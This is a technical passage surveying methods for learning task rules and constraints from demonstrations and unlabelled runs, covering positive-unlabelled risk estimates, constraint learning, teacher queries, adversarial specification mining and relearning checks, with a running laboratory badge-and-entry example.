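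The estimate for b AND F e is negative, which is impossible because no formula can misclassify fewer than zero traces. The error arises because the formula accepts both demonstrations, so the calculation assumes it accepts all six successes, when it accepts only five.

*Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) explains that the bracket can fall far below zero in practice and that the usual remedy is to replace a negative value with zero. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) uses this clipped version in reinforcement learning to avoid severe overfitting. In the laboratory, clipping removes the narrow formulas' advantage but leaves them tied with the intended formula, so a learner that breaks ties by size will choose b AND F e instead of the intended one.

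A third demonstration, wbe, would break the tie by raising the estimate for b AND F e to 3/27 while leaving the estimate for the intended formula at zero. Randomly chosen successes would eventually include wbe, but a visitor with fixed habits may never produce it.

The result also depends on π, which the learner rarely knows. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applies the risk formula to robot recordings and sets π to 0.5. In the laboratory, that value would give zero clipped risk to any formula that accepts both demonstrations and at most 13 visits. The smallest such formula is b. If π were 2/27, only a formula that accepts nothing beyond the two demonstrations could have zero clipped risk. Choosing π therefore has much the same effect as choosing a size limit.

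Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, note that most earlier work assumes that successes are sampled at random, that π is known, or both. They prove upper and lower bounds on how many examples a learner needs when π is unknown.

### Rewards and constraints learned from unlabelled runs

When a robot learns by imitation, its own runs can become wrong negatives as it improves. In adversarial imitation learning, a network learns to distinguish the expert's runs from the robot's, and the robot earns rewards for runs the network mistakes for the expert's. At first, most of the robot's runs fail, so treating them all as negative does little harm. Later, many succeed, and the network can separate these from the expert's runs only by irrelevant details. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2021) treats the robot's runs as unlabelled to avoid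 this.

Not every method called positive-unlabelled corrects for the positives among its unlabelled examples. *Dexora* (2026), a system for controlling two-armed robots, starts with a set of good demonstrations, about 15% of the total, which its developers checked by replaying them. It calls its training objective positive-unlabelled, but the published equation pushes the scores of all the rest towards zero without correcting for the good ones among them. This amounts to labelling every other demonstration as negative. The damage is limited because the system keeps all scores between 0.1 and 0.9 and uses them only to weight the demonstrations in training.

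For constraints, Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, reject the random-sample assumption as unrealistic. It would require the demonstrator and the learner's own controller to spend their time in the permitted area in similar ways. Their method uses distance instead:

1. Train a controller to earn high rewards while obeying the constraint learned so far.
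2. Keep its runs that earn more than the demonstrations. As in Chou and colleagues' method, such a run has probably broken a rule somewhere.
3. Label a state on these runs forbidden only if it is further than a chosen distance from the demonstrated states. Leave most of the closer ones unlabelled.
4. Train a network to separate the demonstrated states from the forbidden ones, and repeat. Keep the forbidden states from earlier rounds so that the network doesn't forget them.

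In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a goal without entering some tall cylinders. From ten demonstrations, the method found 94% of the forbidden region, and the resulting controller broke the real constraint on fewer than 1% of steps. However, only 48% of the region it marked as forbidden was actually forbidden. A robot can safely follow such a rule, but if the rule were used to judge other robots, it would reject many harmless paths.

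The distance threshold controls this trade-off. At zero, the method forbids nearly everything the demonstrator didn't visit, which is the closed-world assumption. Peng and Billard acknowledge that the threshold can be tricky to choose and that the results depend on it quite strongly. For an 18-dimensional simulated robot, they chose it by guessing that about 80% of the states an unconstrained controller visited were forbidden.

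*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) also uses similarity to the demonstrations. It generates negatives from random behaviour, but discards any run that overlaps with part of an expert demonstration, to avoid labelling accidental successes as failures. If two consecutive events in common count as an overlap, this filter removes all four successes in the laboratory example, because each includes a badge followed immediately by an entry, as bew does. The seven remaining visits (bbb, eee, eeb, ebb, www, wwb and wbb) are all real failures, and two of them test the order.

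The filter also discards 14 real failures, including the near miss ebw. The intended formula now fits all the labels, but so does the smaller formula b AND F e. Removing wrong negatives gives the learner no evidence that wbe is acceptable.

### Asking a teacher

Some tasks allow a partial check without a teacher. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a reward model to judge a language model's written reasoning. Labelling all the expert's solutions as good and all the language model's as bad would mostly teach the reward model to recognise the expert's style. The method therefore labels a language model's solution positive if its answer matches the expert's and negative otherwise. It also adds corrupted copies of the expert's solutions as negatives, so that the expert's style appears in both the positives and the negatives.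 A matching answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, but it is better evidence of it than who wrote the solution.

A teacher can judge the whole run. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) builds on the table-setting work from 2018. The robot starts with two demonstrations and estimates the probability of each candidate formula. It then performs a run whose chance of being acceptable is as close to 50% as it can find, and asks the teacher whether the run was acceptable. The robot uses the answer to update the probabilities and choose another run.

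Suppose the robot starts with the five formulas from the first laboratory table and the probabilities that the size principle gave them after bew and bwe. The visit wbe has a 49% chance of being acceptable, so the robot performs it first. The teacher approves, which eliminates b AND F e. If the remaining formulas keep their relative probabilities, ebw now has a 29% chance of being acceptable. No other visit is closer to 50%, so the robot performs ebw next. The teacher rejects it, which eliminates the three formulas that are too broad and leaves only the intended one. A longer list of candidates would need more than two answers.

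Shah and colleagues compared three ways of teaching in a simulated world with up to five places to visit and five threats to avoid. One learner chose its own queries, another performed random actions and asked about those, and the third received extra demonstrations. All three saw the same number of runs. The researchers tested one to six queries, with 200 simulated tasks for each number.

The learner that chose its queries came closest to the correct formula, and its lead grew with the number of runs. The learner that saw only demonstrations was about as confident but less accurate. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated, identical demonstrations made it confident in formulas with too many rules. Asking about a run that breaks a suspected rule can expose this error.

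People also taught a real robot to set a table, each with two demonstrations and three queries. For all 27 participants with available results, the robot then set the table correctly in all three test runs. However, the most probable formula exactly matched the correct one for only 16 of them. The test runs couldn't reveal unnecessary rules, because following them doesn't spoil a table setting.

The simulations assumed that the teacher never makes a mistake. A real teacher could mislabel a run, and the 2018 likelihood model would then treat that label as strong evidence. The method is also limited in practice because the robot has to perform a run that may well fail. This is harmless with plates and forks, but a medical device or a car would need a simulator or a recording.

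### Running software to find exceptions

For software, a running program can sometimes take the teacher's place. Kang and Lo (2020), in *Adversarial Specification Mining*, learn how programmers may use a Java class, a package of data and operations such as a list. A trace is a sequence of operations on one object. Their system, DICE, tries to disprove the rules it has just learned:

1. Run an initial set of tests and record the traces.
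2. Fill in six templates, such as "A is never followed by B", with every pair of operations. Keep each rule that the traces support at least once and never contradict.
3. Search for a test that breaks one of these rules. An evolutionary program repeatedly alters its most promising tests. It ranks a trace that breaks the rule first, then one that follows it, then one that contains only some of the relevant operations.
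4. Discard traces that cause an error or leave a file or connection open, since these may show incorrect use.
5. Drop every rule that a remaining trace breaks, and build an automaton from the traces and the surviving rules.

These counterexamples are new successes, so they remove rules that are too narrow.

Experts had judged every possible rule for three of the classes. Kang and Lo gave DICE all these rules, of which an average of 622 per class were false. DICE disproved all but an average of 42 false rules per class, while the standard test generator it was built on failed to disprove 186. DICE also found a valid trace that the reference model for another class wrongly rejected, so Kang and Lo corrected the model.

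On 11 classes, the final automata averaged an F1 score of 87.8 out of 100, compared with 68.4 for the best earlier system. Only part of this gain came from looking for exceptions, because Kang and Lo's automaton builder already scored 84.1 with tests from the standard generator.

A learner can disprove and drop a false rule yet be unable to learn the correct one. In one class, the rule "after the program reports that no items are left, nobody asks for the next item" is false, because a reset in between makes items available again. The correct rule involves three operations, but the templates allow only two, so the learner can't express it.

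The method also assumes that a run without an error or a leak is acceptable. If the laboratory door stayed locked until someone showed a badge, trying to enter first would cause an error, and the filter would discard the attempt. If the door were unlocked, ebw would run without an error, and the method would wrongly reject the real rule that the badge comes before entry.

### Relearning under different assumptions

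When no teacher or suitable program is available, a researcher can learn the formula again with a different generator, baseline or size limit, and keep only the rules that appear each time. Existing experiments show that these choices matter, but they don't test whether the recurring rules are more likely to be correct.

Kang and Lo varied how many rounds their search could go without finding a new exception before it restarted. The average F1 score was 64.5 with a limit of 50 rounds, 87.8 with 100 and 86.7 with 150. Using only a quarter of the initial tests lowered the score slightly, from 87.8 to 86.8. But the models learned for Java's ArrayList class were consistently poor, scoring between 25 and 30 in all of these experiments.

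Lee and colleagues ran another check of this kind when they retrained their robot reward model without altered recordings. Comparing the versions shows which judgments depend on the invented failures, but it can't show which version is right without separate labels.

In the laboratory example, comparing results under different size limits removes one false requirement but not another. With a limit of 4, a learner that prefers narrow formulas may return b AND F e. With a limit of 7, it may return b AND F e AND F w. Keeping only what the two formulas share removes F w, the false requirement to wait. It doesn't remove b, the false requirement to show the badge at the first step, because the learner prefers narrow formulas under both limits and both demonstrations begin with a badge.

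A different generator can make matters worse. Suppose the researcher also labels the four swapped visits (ebw, web, wbe and ewb) as failures. The smallest consistent formula is then b. The three results now share only the rule that the badge comes first, so the check discards the real requirement to enter and keeps the false one. Their agreement is weak evidence for that rule, because all three rely on the same two demonstrations and one of the swapped visits, wbe, is wrongly labeled a failure.

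A check is more useful if it changes the assumption behind the error. Among the four formulas compared earlier under two chance baselines, uniform random behaviour favours b AND F e, while the baseline of visitors who wear their badges on a cord favours F e AND F w. The two formulas share only F e. Keeping only this shared rule removes both false requirements but leaves a formula that is too broad.
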